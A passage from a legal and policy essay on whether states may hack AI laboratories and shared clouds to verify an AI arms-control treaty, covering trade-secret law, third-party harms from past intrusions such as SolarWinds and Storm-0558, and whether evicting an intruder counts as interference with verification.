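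Russell Buchan takes the opposing view, according to CCDCOE. The main treaty that might support a ban is the 1994 agreement on trade-related intellectual property (TRIPS), which binds World Trade Organization members, including the United States and China. Article 39 requires each member to let companies prevent others from acquiring their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The argument is that a government that has promised to protect foreign companies' secrets cannot in good faith steal them.

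Article 39 of TRIPS is usually read as setting the protection each member must provide under its own law. China must therefore give an American company a remedy against theft in China, but the article does not obviously regulate what Chinese intelligence does to a server in California. An intelligence service that keeps what it takes is also not engaged in commerce, so the article's standard of "honest commercial practices" may not apply to it. CCDCOE finds no international consensus that TRIPS protects trade secrets from a foreign state's spies.

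TRIPS has more force once an intelligence service passes a stolen trade secret to a company in its own country. If the company uses the secret, Article 39 requires that country to let the victim act against anyone who knew it was stolen. The treaty therefore gives some support to a rule about how states use stolen secrets, even if it does not prevent the theft.

It is unclear whether a laboratory could sue the foreign government itself. States are normally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts over governmental acts, but not commercial ones. Erica Häger and Carolina Dackö, whom CCDCOE cites, argue that courts should treat economic espionage that violates intellectual property rights as commercial. A state that had hacked a laboratory to check compliance with a treaty would reply that verification is plainly a governmental act, and the court would have to decide whether to accept that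 argument.

### Recent accusations of theft from AI companies

Most recent public accusations of copying from AI companies concern distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's public model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the rival's capabilities without breaking into the rival's internal systems or copying the weights.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

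The American government took up the complaint in September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning accusing six China-based companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The accused companies included DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026).

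Some coverage attributed the campaigns to the Chinese state. One headline was *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), though Townsend's summary refers to China-based AI companies. The difference matters under the 2015 understanding, which covers companies only if their government knowingly supports them. It is also doubtful that distillation is "cyber-enabled theft", because the models' owners offer answers to anyone who opens an account. The complaint is that these customers lied about who they were or broke the terms of service.

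The clearest recent accusation of intrusion concerns people who work on AI policy rather than the laboratories' servers. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint said a China-aligned group had posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal AI policy experts' logins (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The experts' email might reveal what Washington is planning, which is ordinary political intelligence and not covered by the 2015 promise.

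These accusations show how the United States would probably react if a state broke into a laboratory and copied a model's weights, though none of them involves such a break-in. A government that calls it an attack when a foreign company copies a model's answers is unlikely to accept a foreign intelligence service copying the model itself, whatever reason the service gives.

### Purpose, use and type of data

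An AI agreement that tried to permit hacking for verification while forbidding theft could distinguish the two in different ways. Under a purpose test, as in the 2015 understanding, whether an intrusion was allowed would depend on why an intelligence service collected the information. Under a use test, it would depend on what the service's government did with the information afterwards. Under a data test, it would depend only on what kind of information the service took.

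Suppose an intelligence service breaks into a laboratory's cluster and copies one folder. The folder contains the log of a single training job that ran on 20,000 H100 chips for ten days. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips would have performed about 7 × 10^24 operations, seven times the upper limit in the MIRI draft. The folder also contains the code for a training method that gives the same results with half the computation. The code would be worth about $2 billion a year to a competitor that spends $4 billion a year on training.

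| Test | Log case | Weights case | The mixed folder | What the victim can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Legitimate if the aim was to check compliance | Legitimate if the service really needed the weights for that | Legitimate, code included, on the same condition | Almost nothing |
| Use | Legitimate if the records serve only verification | Legitimate if nobody runs or studies the model for gain | Depends on where the code goes | Occasional misuse, but never its absence |
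| Type of data | Legitimate if the agreement lists job and power records | Theft | The log is legitimate and the code is theft | Sometimes what was in the files that left |

The purpose test is the most favorable to the intruder. A service could say that it copied the whole folder because sorting files inside a hostile network is slow and risky, and this might well be true. Governments also have mixed motives. The service may want to prove a treaty violation while other officials are pleased to have the code, and the 2015 wording leaves unclear whether commercial intent must be the main motive or only one of several. Evidence of intent would be in the service's orders and reports, which it will not show to the victim.

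When FireEye investigated intrusions, it could usually tell traditional espionage from commercial theft by the targets and the data taken. But it often saw hackers take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security and economic ends equally well. It concluded that nobody could classify these cases with confidence without seeing how the data was used. Theft of almost anything valuable from an AI laboratory would also be hard to classify, because the same model can be used to write advertisements and plan cyberattacks.

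Mixed motives don't matter under the use test. If the service gives the log to the treaty's technical body and locks the code away, it has done the laboratory little commercial harm. But the code stays useful for as long as the method does, so the copy could still do harm if it reached a domestic laboratory a year later. It could also get there without anyone deciding to share it, for example if an analyst who had studied it took a job in industry.

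A company might sometimes catch misuse by recognizing its own model in a rival's product, from distinctive errors or a hidden marker it had planted. A stolen training method is harder to trace, since competing laboratories often arrive at similar ideas independently. A company that sees no sign of misuse cannot rule it out, because a government could use a stolen model in secret. Military use might give no company a competitive advantage, in which case the 2015 wording would allow it, but it would still give the rival state a capability that the agreement was supposed to limit.

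A test based on what data was taken is the only one for which the victim has its own evidence. Its network records may show which files an intruder opened and how much data left the building. Theft of model weights is especially hard to disguise because the files are so large. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, whereas a summary of job records might fit in a few megabytes.

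Even this check often fails. Code is also small, so the amount of data taken will not show whether an intruder took the log, the code or both. FireEye describes hackers compressing files into archives before moving them, and an encrypted archive hides its contents. A skilled intruder may also delete the records of what he did, and the laboratory can investigate only the intrusions it discovers.

Evidence of a violation and commercial secrets also overlap. A competitor could learn from a training log how many chips the laboratory has, how well it uses them and when its next model might be ready, all of which is confidential business information. The code is the most valuable file in the folder, and it could also prove a second violation, because the MIRI draft restricts research into training methods of this kind. If an agreement let inspecting states take only job and power records, it would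 protect the laboratory's code, but those states would miss that violation.

A data test looks like the best of the three, because the two governments could agree on a list in advance and argue about facts instead of motives. The log case passes that test if the service takes nothing else, but the weights case does not. Passing any of these tests would show only that the operation was not commercial theft. The operation could still violate sovereignty, and the laboratory's government would not have to let it continue.

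### Criminal law

The intruder is probably committing a crime in the target's country, whatever an agreement says about national technical means. CCDCOE notes that the target state's domestic law usually prohibits cyber espionage even where international law does not. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization. It exempts the authorized intelligence activities of American agencies, but not foreign ones.

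American trade secret law is also stricter than the position American diplomats defend abroad, which distinguishes commercial espionage from security espionage. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes anyone who steals a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and the benefit does not have to be commercial. If a Chinese officer told an American court that he had copied a laboratory's secret code to help his government check a treaty, he would come close to admitting the crime.

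A promise between governments not to interfere with each other's monitoring would not by itself repeal these laws. To protect the people who carry out intrusions, the two governments would have to include that protection in the agreement and probably change their criminal codes. Rosenstein warned in 2018 that a foreign state's protection gives hackers "no free pass to violate American laws."

Prosecution is little threat to officers who work from a desk in their own country and never travel, but a much greater one to an on-site agent or anyone who goes abroad. In 2018 Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, to the United States, where a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for plotting to steal aircraft engine technology.

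## Harm to third parties from intrusions into shared clouds

In the cloud case, the laboratory shares a provider in a third country with customers who have nothing to do with AI. By contrast, a satellite that photographs a missile field collects nothing from third parties, because the field has only one owner.

Cloud customers often share physical machines, separated only by the provider's software. Even a customer that rents whole machines, as a big training run usually requires, relies on the same storage and management systems as everyone else. Customers also log in through a common identity system, which issues tokens, digital passes showing that a user has logged in, and signs them with a secret key. Anyone who steals that key can forge tokens. Providers and customers also buy software from the same suppliers, so one flaw or one doctored update can reach thousands of organizations.

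An intrusion into a shared cloud can harm third parties in four ways. It can expose their data, or weaken their security in a way that criminals then exploit. It can force them to shut systems down and pay for an investigation, even if nobody took anything from them. It can also undermine their trust in the provider, because they cannot tell whether the intruder has gone.

### SolarWinds, Exchange and the 2023 email intrusion

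The best evidence on these harms comes from three espionage campaigns that American officials attributed to Russia and China. None of them involved treaty verification, but an intelligence service verifying a treaty might use the same methods.

SolarWinds makes Orion, software for managing computer networks. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022), Russia's foreign intelligence service breached the company's network as early as January 2019. The intruders hid a back door in an Orion update, which about 18,000 organizations installed in 2020. In February 2021 the White House said the intruders had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

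The intruders seem to have taken nothing from the other organizations, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the back door. But each organization still had a back door in software with wide control over its network, and had to find out whether anyone had used it. In December 2020 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. GAO found that some agencies were still responding to the intrusion in January 2022.

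The 2021 intrusions into Microsoft Exchange Server spread much further. Organizations run this email software on their own machines, so these were not strictly cloud intrusions, but all the servers had the same flaws. Microsoft said nearly 400,000 servers were potentially at risk. According to the White House, hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks before Microsoft released a fix on March 2, leaving mostly private victims with "significant remediation costs".

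Other groups then copied the method, and within about ten days criminals were using it to install ransomware. The intruders had also left behind web shells, small programs that let someone control a server remotely. According to GAO, these kept working after owners fixed the original flaws. Many owners did not know the web shells were there. In April 2021 the FBI obtained court permission to delete them from hundreds of privately owned computers in the United States.

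The 2023 case involved a true cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest official account. The board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, found that a China-linked group called Storm-0558 had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer email, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in 2021. But a flaw in how Exchange Online checked login tokens let the group use it to open organizations' mailboxes too.

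Storm-0558 could therefore read essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. It entered mailboxes at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several victims were American officials who dealt with China, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador in Beijing. The victims outside the United States included four government bodies, three companies and four educational institutions. They may all have been intended targets, though the board could not learn why the group chose the British ones.

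The harm to everyone else was mostly expense, lost time and uncertainty. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for extra logging and written its own alerts. The Commerce Department had not bought the logging, so it could not fully reconstruct what the intruders had done. Britain's cybersecurity agency spent two days collecting victims' devices because of a theory that turned out to be wrong. Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam.

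Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, and nine months later it still did not know which was right. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation. It soon realized that it had no evidence for part of that explanation, but took six months to correct it. The Cyber Safety Review Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys. Even customers whose mail had not been read had no good way to judge whether the service was safe.

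The board blamed much of this on Microsoft, which lacked protections that other providers had. Better security would have prevented most of the harm, but a verifying service would look for providers with these weaknesses and would have a reason to hope that nobody fixed them.

### The emergency repair of PHP

Outsiders can suffer serious harm even when few intrusions take place. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released urgent fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Researchers had used AI to find the flaws, and governments and companies around the world shut down websites the same day, according to The New Indian Express' *Websites go dark worldwide after critical security flaws found using AI* (2026).

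The Wikimedia Foundation took some systems offline, which cut some readers off from parts of Wikipedia. 阿利恩 Alion (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* that the websites of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity center also went down. Security agencies in Britain, the European Union and the United States had advised organizations to consider disconnecting if they could not install the patch immediately.

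Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the repair was released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). In the days after the release, attacks succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but the feared widespread attacks had not appeared, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

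Perhaps it had, but website owners had to decide before they knew how bad the attacks would be. In November another PHP flaw reopened the same route of attack despite the earlier repair (Arghire 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

### Flaws kept secret for verification

Software can stay vulnerable without a spy agency's involvement. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small group of PHP's maintainers had known about one bug for two years. There is no sign that a government had been keeping the PHP flaws secret. But an intelligence service that finds such a flaw has to choose between telling the software's developers and keeping it for its own operations. If it keeps the flaw, everyone who runs the software remains vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

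The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how badly intrusion tools can harm third parties. Hackers published tools, reportedly stolen from the NSA, including one that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. About four weeks after the tools were published, ransomware that the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea used the flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England, including 46 that had no infected machines.

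Besides the danger of theft, outsiders may independently discover a flaw that a service is keeping secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, if discoveries are independent, a service holding 20 flaws would have about a 69 percent chance of seeing at least one disclosed in the first year. Other researchers at the time thought the rate was higher, and it has probably risen since, because AI models can now search code for flaws, as they did with PHP. A higher rate makes a secret flaw less useful to the service holding it and more dangerous for everyone else.

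The service should be held responsible for only part of an emergency like the one in October. The flaw exists whether or not a government knows about it, and owners have to repair it once it becomes known. But secrecy allows more time in which criminals may find the flaw first, and it adds a risk that the service's own tools leak. The service imposes these risks on people who have no say in the matter. They may be small for a program that only AI laboratories use, but for something like PHP they extend to most of the internet.

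Verification could harm third parties more than ordinary espionage does, because checking a limit on training runs requires access for as long as the agreement lasts. Whenever a cloud provider fixed the flaw an intelligence agency was using, the agency would need another way in. A stolen password would sometimes be enough, but a government that relied on hacking to check an agreement would have a lasting reason to keep flaws secret. International law does not clearly forbid keeping them secret. UN members have agreed to encourage the responsible reporting of flaws, but only as a voluntary norm.

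### The rights of the host state

The cloud case also raises a legal problem that the other test cases do not, because the state hosting the servers can apply its own view of sovereignty, regardless of the two rivals' views. Germany would probably ask how serious the effects were, while an African host could cite the African Union's stricter position. Terry argues that African views deserve particular weight because the ICJ looks to the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected" when it identifies customary law, and African states are especially vulnerable to cyber espionage. Countries whose economies depend on hosting others' data could make a similar claim.

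Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. The United States has not ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law. So even if Washington and Beijing expressly agreed that each could hack the other's laboratories, a third state hosting the laboratories' cloud servers would keep its right to object, evict and prosecute the intruder, and warn the laboratory.

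The host's objection could also weaken the operation's protection between the two rivals. The SALT wording protects only lawful means, and it does not limit lawfulness to duties owed to the other party. A rival could therefore argue that the promise not to interfere does not cover an operation that violated the host's sovereignty. The spying state would answer that only the host can complain about a wrong to the host. The text seems to favor the rival slightly, but nobody appears to have tested the point.

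If the host country joined the agreement, much of this difficulty would disappear, because it would itself be bound by the promise. The MIRI draft allows for this, since it envisions a broad coalition. But a government that joined could accept the risk only for itself, and other countries' ministries and companies might keep data in the same cloud.

A spying state might argue that the host is at fault for letting a rival break its treaty promise by training on the host's soil. In its 1949 ruling on Britain's minesweeping, the ICJ also held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, a duty lawyers call due diligence. The argument looks weak. If the duty went that far, it would hold a country to a treaty it never joined, which the rule on third states is supposed to prevent. The host would also have to know about the training run, and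 a spying state that told the host could ask for an inspection instead.

Due diligence may cause more trouble for the intruder than for the host. Hackers commonly work through rented servers in other countries to hide where they are. Storm-0558 used a server rented from an American company, and US investigators used a legal demand to get a copy of its disk from the company. If an operation was unlawful, a third country that discovered such traffic might owe the victims a duty to stop it, and a verification treaty between two other states would not excuse it from that duty. How far the duty applies to computer networks is disputed. A UN group of experts included a version of it among its voluntary norms in 2015, and Britain and Israel have doubted that it is a binding rule for cyberspace.

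Privacy law is a further constraint, mainly on European governments. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with anyone's privacy or correspondence. It would do little to restrain the two governments most likely to be involved, because China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and the United States has long maintained that its duties under it do not extend to people outside American territory. In Europe, however, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2023 that Britain had to respect the privacy of two people living abroad whose communications its agencies might have intercepted, because the interference took place in Britain.

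The host state may also have duties. In *Regulating Transnational Dissident Cyber Espionage*, Anstis (2023) proposes international rules against states that hack their exiled critics, and notes that human rights law obliges governments to protect people within their borders. One of her examples is Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London who sued Saudi Arabia for allegedly infecting his phone with spyware. An English judge let the claim go ahead in 2022. Anstis deliberately excludes spying between governments, and a log of chip use contains little private information beyond some engineers' names. But a shared cloud also stores other people's messages and medical records, and a host that agreed to let a foreign service search it would have to explain how it was protecting those people.

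### Whether careful targeting is enough

A defender of intrusion can reply that these objections apply only to careless hacking, because a professional intelligence service would enter one customer's account, copy one file and leave without anyone else noticing. How far this is possible depends on how the service gains access.

| Way in | Who is exposed | What restraint can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
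|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own password | The laboratory and its staff | Nearly all harm to other customers | The host state's objection |
| A secret flaw in shared software | Everyone who runs the software | Harm from the service's own use | Somebody else finding the flaw |
| The provider's signing key | Every customer the key can reach | The reading of other customers' data | The cost of checking, and the loss of trust |
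| A supplier's update | Everyone who installs it | Further intrusion through the back door | The back door itself |

The SolarWinds intruders and Storm-0558, the group behind the 2023 intrusion, were both selective. Microsoft believed that Storm-0558 limited its own operation, weighing what it wanted to learn against the risk of getting caught. This restraint was meant to keep the operation secret, so it protected other customers only as long as secrecy required leaving them alone. The Exchange campaign shows how quickly that can change. It began with a few targets and grew into mass exploitation in the days around the patch, when the intruders had little left to lose by being noticed.

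An intruder's restraint protects third parties less once the provider discovers the intrusion. The provider cannot rely on the intruder's account of what he looked at, so it has to investigate everything he could have reached. The cost of the investigation therefore depends more on his access than on how he used it. A government might promise in advance to touch only job records, but in the first days of an investigation the provider could not tell its intrusion from one by someone with the same access and worse intentions.

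Entering a laboratory's cloud account with the laboratory's own password is by far the least harmful method for the provider's other customers. If every operation worked this way, the objection that intrusions harm third parties would be fairly weak. But the laboratory may be able to edit the records in its account, so an intelligence service verifying a treaty has reason to seek the provider's billing and power records too, which are harder for the laboratory to falsify. To reach those, the service has to enter systems that all the customers share.

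## Whether removing an intruder is interference with verification

A laboratory or cloud provider that finds an intruder in its systems will normally remove them and block the route they used. If the intruder works for a government that is checking compliance with an AI agreement, and the agreement repeats the SALT promise not to interfere with national technical means of verification, that government might call the removal a breach.

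The promise binds governments, but most security teams work for companies. International law generally holds a state responsible for a company's conduct only if the state directed or controlled it, so a laboratory that removes an intruder on its own initiative probably does not put its government in breach. A government acts when it orders a defense, as when CISA told federal agencies to disconnect Orion, or carries one out, as when the FBI deleted web shells from private computers. The promise would therefore most restrict a country whose government runs its laboratories or closely supervises their security. An agreement could also require each government to restrain its companies, but neither the SALT wording nor the MIRI draft does.

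### What counts as interference

The treaties do not define interference, but the American government's article-by-article analysis of New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia, gives examples. *New START ABA* says that a party may not "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere" with the other's technical means. The first three acts all disable the collector's instrument. "Otherwise interfere" is broader, but general words at the end of a list usually cover only things similar to those listed. Removing an intruder changes only the defender's own computer and leaves the equipment in the intruder's office working as before.

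Removing an intruder usually means deleting software he has installed on the target's machine. This destroys part of his collection system, so a defender of intrusion could call it interference. But a microphone hidden in a wall is also part of a collection system, and it would be surprising if the SALT agreements had barred either side from removing the other's microphones.

Ordinary security measures fit more naturally under the ban on concealment, which has exceptions for normal operations. New START's ban did not apply to cover or concealment practices at missile bases, or to shelters that protect weapons from the weather, because forbidding them would have disrupted normal operations. Passwords, encryption and software repairs are part of normal operations at a data center. A laboratory that started encrypting its job records only after an agreement took effect would have a weaker claim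 to the exception.

Encryption caused a similar argument in the 1980s. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* accused the Soviet Union of interfering with verification by jamming American satellites after shooting down a Korean airliner in 1983, and by encrypting the signals from its missile tests. If the facts were right, the jamming was clearly interference. Intelligence experts reportedly found it precise and timed to coincide with missile flights. Encryption was less clearly interference, because the listener's antenna still receives the signal. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, let each side encrypt except where this impeded verification, and it treated encryption that did so as concealment.

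In *An Inference about Interference*, Koplow (2014) argues for a much broader reading, in which testing an anti-satellite weapon already breaks the promise if it creates debris, since the debris will sooner or later interfere with a verification satellite. On this reading, a state can interfere without targeting anything, so a routine software repair might count if it happened to end a rival's access. Koplow expects most readers to find his thesis surprising. Even if he is right about debris, a repair is different because it affects only the defender's own property, whereas debris endangers satellites where they are entitled to be.

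The 2010 US space policy used a narrower phrase, treating "purposeful interference" with space systems as an infringement of a nation's rights. But the policy did not define the term, as Arms Control Wonk's *Purposeful Interference* (2010) points out.

### What a defender might do

Some defensive acts look much more like interference than others. The table lists five, from least to most like interference. Its third column assumes, for the sake of argument, that the promise covers access inside a computer system.

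| Act | What it affects | If the promise covers the intrusion | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a flaw nobody is using | A possible way in | Not interference | Allowed |
| Prosecuting the operators | People, usually after the event | Arguable | Allowed |
| Expelling a discovered intruder | Access in use | Probably interference | Allowed |
| Feeding the intruder false data | What he learns | Interference, and probably concealment | Allowed, unless it also deceives lawful monitoring |
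| Hacking back | The verifying state's own systems | Clearly interference | Needs its own legal justification |

Repairing a flaw that no one has used does not interrupt any verification, because none is under way through it. A rival may have been saving the flaw for later, but a promise not to interfere with a technical means of verification does not require a state to preserve every opportunity to use one. If it did, a state could not build a roof over a factory that a rival might someday want to photograph by satellite.

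Prosecution is harder to classify as interference because it punishes people without touching their equipment, and the treaties have dealt with people separately. START I, for example, put its ban on interfering with inspectors in a protocol on inspections, not in the clause on technical means. Still, a government that had agreed to let an operation continue could hardly jail the people who ran it without defeating the purpose of its promise.

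False data is worse for the verifying state than expulsion, because an expelled intruder knows he has lost access, while a deceived one may report that the laboratory is complying. The closest Cold War equivalent would be a dummy missile placed where a satellite would photograph it. Even without deliberate deception, it is hard to know how far to trust copied records.

Intent matters because security teams also use decoys against ordinary criminals. A folder of worthless code with an attractive name contains no information about treaty compliance. Planting a forged job record of a small training run during a large one, however, is an attempt to hide a violation.

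Hacking back means breaking into the intruder's systems to disable them or delete what he took. If the original intrusion was protected, hacking back would be as clear a breach as blinding a satellite. If the intrusion was unlawful, the victim's government might defend hacking back as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use, within limits, to make another state stop breaking the law. A government that retaliates against the wrong state has no such defense, and that mistake is easy to make when an intruder uses rented servers abroad. A private laboratory that hacked back would usually commit a crime under its own country's law.

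### Satellites, aircraft and spies

The promise not to interfere with verification was written for the case of a state jamming a satellite, which is outside that state's territory and has a right to be there.

An aircraft over the target's territory is in a different position. In explaining the clause in START I, the American government gave a state's right not to have its airspace violated as an example of the "generally recognized principles" that technical means must respect. On that reading, the promise not to interfere doesn't protect a spy plane that crosses the border, and the target may force it to leave. Whether the target may also shoot it down depends on other rules about the use of force. Expelling a hacker doesn't raise that question because it injures nobody.

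A government that arrests a spy only has to apply its own criminal law. The Soviets sentenced the U-2 pilot, Francis Gary Powers, to ten years' confinement and exchanged him in 1962 for a Soviet spy in American custody. If a spy has diplomatic immunity, the government can expel them without giving a reason. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a hypothetical case for lawyers, a state responds to the hacking of its companies by expelling several of the responsible state's diplomats.

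Removing a remote intruder seems closest to expelling a spy, because the defender uses authority over their own system to end access they never granted. It would be more like jamming if the defender had to attack equipment abroad, as happens in hacking back.

### The argument that eviction breaches the treaty

Someone who thinks that eviction violates the promise needs to establish four things:

1. The intruder is using a national technical means lawfully to check compliance.
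2. The promise protects access inside a computer system as well as observation from outside.
3. The defender knows that the intruder is checking compliance, or the promise applies even if he does not know.
4. Ending the intruder's access interferes with his means of verification.

The target can nearly always dispute the first premise, because governments disagree about whether remote copying violates sovereignty. Similar legal doubts did not expose satellites to interference. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space systems, report that a Soviet legal scholar was still arguing in 1979 that it was unlawful to use satellites to gather intelligence beyond what the treaties required. But to act on that view, the Soviet Union would have had to attack American satellites, which would have invited attacks on its own. A security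 team can remove an intruder in an afternoon at almost no risk, so a government that doubts the legality of hacking has little reason to tolerate it.

The history of the phrase counts against the second premise, because the phrase protected instruments that recorded what the target left exposed. An AI agreement may well need to protect more than that, which would be a good reason for negotiators to add a right of access, but it does not show that the old wording already grants one.

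The third premise is about knowledge, which the clause does not mention. A strict reader could say that a party can interfere without knowing it, and Koplow's argument about debris depends on something like this. On a network, this reading would put a government in breach whenever its security staff unknowingly removed a treaty monitor along with the criminals. The law of treaties allows an interpreter to look beyond a text's literal meaning when it leads to a manifestly unreasonable result, and this result seems to qualify. If a breach requires knowledge, though, a defender who does not know who the intruder is cannot commit one by removing him.

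Someone who accepts the first three premises will probably accept the fourth, because if the monitor has a right to be inside and the defender knows it, removing the monitor is hard to describe as anything but interference. The argument fails earlier, most clearly at the second premise.

### Telling a monitor from a thief

A security team may see an account behaving oddly, an unfamiliar program or a large transfer of data without knowing the intruder's purpose. A treaty monitor, a commercial thief, a saboteur and a criminal gang may all enter with the same stolen password, and all will first look around to see what the system contains. Even an intruder who copies only job records might be planning to steal the newest model, since the records show which machines hold it.

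Defenders usually act before they know who the intruder is. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had repaired the flaw, expelled the intruder and told the police by July 16, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The source became public only on July 21, about ten days after the intrusion began, when OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as responsible. In CCDCOE's scenario, the victim state needs more than a year to work out who was behind the operation.

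If a government waits for an explanation before removing an intruder, the intruder could have time to copy a model's weights. Under the MIRI draft's dispute procedure, a government that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. At one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy the roughly 700 gigabytes of DeepSeek-R1's weights in about an hour and a half.

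The draft makes identification harder because its Article XII allows cyber sabotage as a last resort. Scher and colleagues would require the party carrying it out to publish an explanation, but would let it wait until after the action has begun if security requires. A government that found a monitor in its cluster would therefore know that the same service, with the same access, might soon be ordered to sabotage the cluster, and its security team could not tell how close the other side was to doing so.

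According to Gleason and Riesbeck, the United States and Russia in practice extended the ban on interference to all of each other's military and intelligence satellites, so neither had to decide which ones were used to verify a treaty. This worked because governments can track satellites and usually know who owns them. A satellite also does no damage to what it photographs.

Applying the same solution to a network would mean leaving alone every intruder who might work for the other party. Suppose a laboratory finds ten intruders in a year, and one is a treaty monitor. If it cannot tell which one, it can protect the monitor only by tolerating the other nine.

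A verifying service could identify itself by digitally signing its software and registering the matching key with the treaty's technical body, which would let a defender rule out criminals. But the signature would prove only who sent the software, and a service could also sign software meant to steal model weights. The signature would also show the laboratory exactly where the service was looking. Few intelligence services would accept this, and one that did would give up most of the advantage of entering secretly.

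Asking the suspected government has similar problems. It may deny a verification operation to protect its methods, and it has every reason to describe theft as verification.

### What follows from each answer

If removing an intruder counted as interference, laboratories would have to leave known intruders in their networks and known flaws unpatched. This would undermine an agreement to limit dangerous models, which depends on keeping existing ones away from governments and groups that have not joined. A laboratory that cannot secure its network cannot keep its model weights from them. Where a laboratory uses a shared cloud, the cloud's other customers would also be exposed.

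The duty would also be hard to enforce. Software suppliers issue patches all the time, and a laboratory could always say it had installed one to keep out criminals. If the laboratory secured its network just before an unusually large training run, the verifying state might cite the timing as evidence of interference, as American experts did with the jamming. But a careful laboratory tightens its security before a large run anyway.

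Laboratories would be reluctant to accept such a duty, since they are likely to be wary even of agreed inspections. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker writes that users of AI chips may oppose verification because they fear it would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. He thinks that developing secure inspection methods in advance could reduce this fear to a level that states managed in nuclear arms control. A secret intrusion would not give the laboratory these safeguards.

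If removing an intruder does not count as interference, hacking is at most tolerated, as it is now. The verifying state keeps its access until someone discovers it, which may take a long time. Nearly two years passed between the first breach of SolarWinds' network and its discovery. But the verifying state can also lose access without warning, possibly during the training run that matters most, and it would have no right to complain.

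This second answer fits the SALT wording better and is more workable. It does not settle whether a defender may also deceive the intruder.

### Three draft clauses

New START expired on February 5, 2026. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* lists a renewed promise not to interfere with technical means among the priorities for future American talks with Russia. Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the old promise or deal with hacking in one of two other ways.

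1. **Silence on cyber means.** The agreement repeats the SALT promise and does not mention hacking. The MIRI draft takes this approach.
2. **Express exclusion.** "National technical means do not include entry into a computer system without the permission of its owner or of the state where it stands."
3. **Eviction without deception.** "A Party may at any time secure its computer systems and remove unauthorized access. No Party may create or alter records of chip use, training or power consumption in order to mislead another Party about compliance."

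Leaving the question out of the treaty is the easiest option to negotiate, and it has some advantages. Gleason and Riesbeck explain that the United States and Russia left technical means undefined to protect their sources and methods, to stay free to use new technology, and to keep a potential cheater unsure of what the other side could see. A government that hacks its rival would value all three. But both sides could tolerate the ambiguity about satellites because they agreed on the central case, and they have no such agreement about hacking. Each time one side removed an intruder, the other could accuse it of cheating. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* likewise says that a proposed ban on interference in space would have to define the forbidden acts and say how anyone would judge compliance.

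Expressly excluding hacking from the treaty's protected methods of verification gives laboratories the most certainty. They could repair flaws and expel intruders without checking whether the treaty allowed it, and third countries would have no reason to fear that the agreement authorized foreign hacking. The verifying state would lose any arguable claim to protection for its intrusions, so it would probably demand stronger inspections in return. It would also hesitate to present hacked records as evidence, because doing so would admit to using a method that the agreement had deliberately left out. The exclusion also would not stop a laboratory from planting false records for hackers to find.

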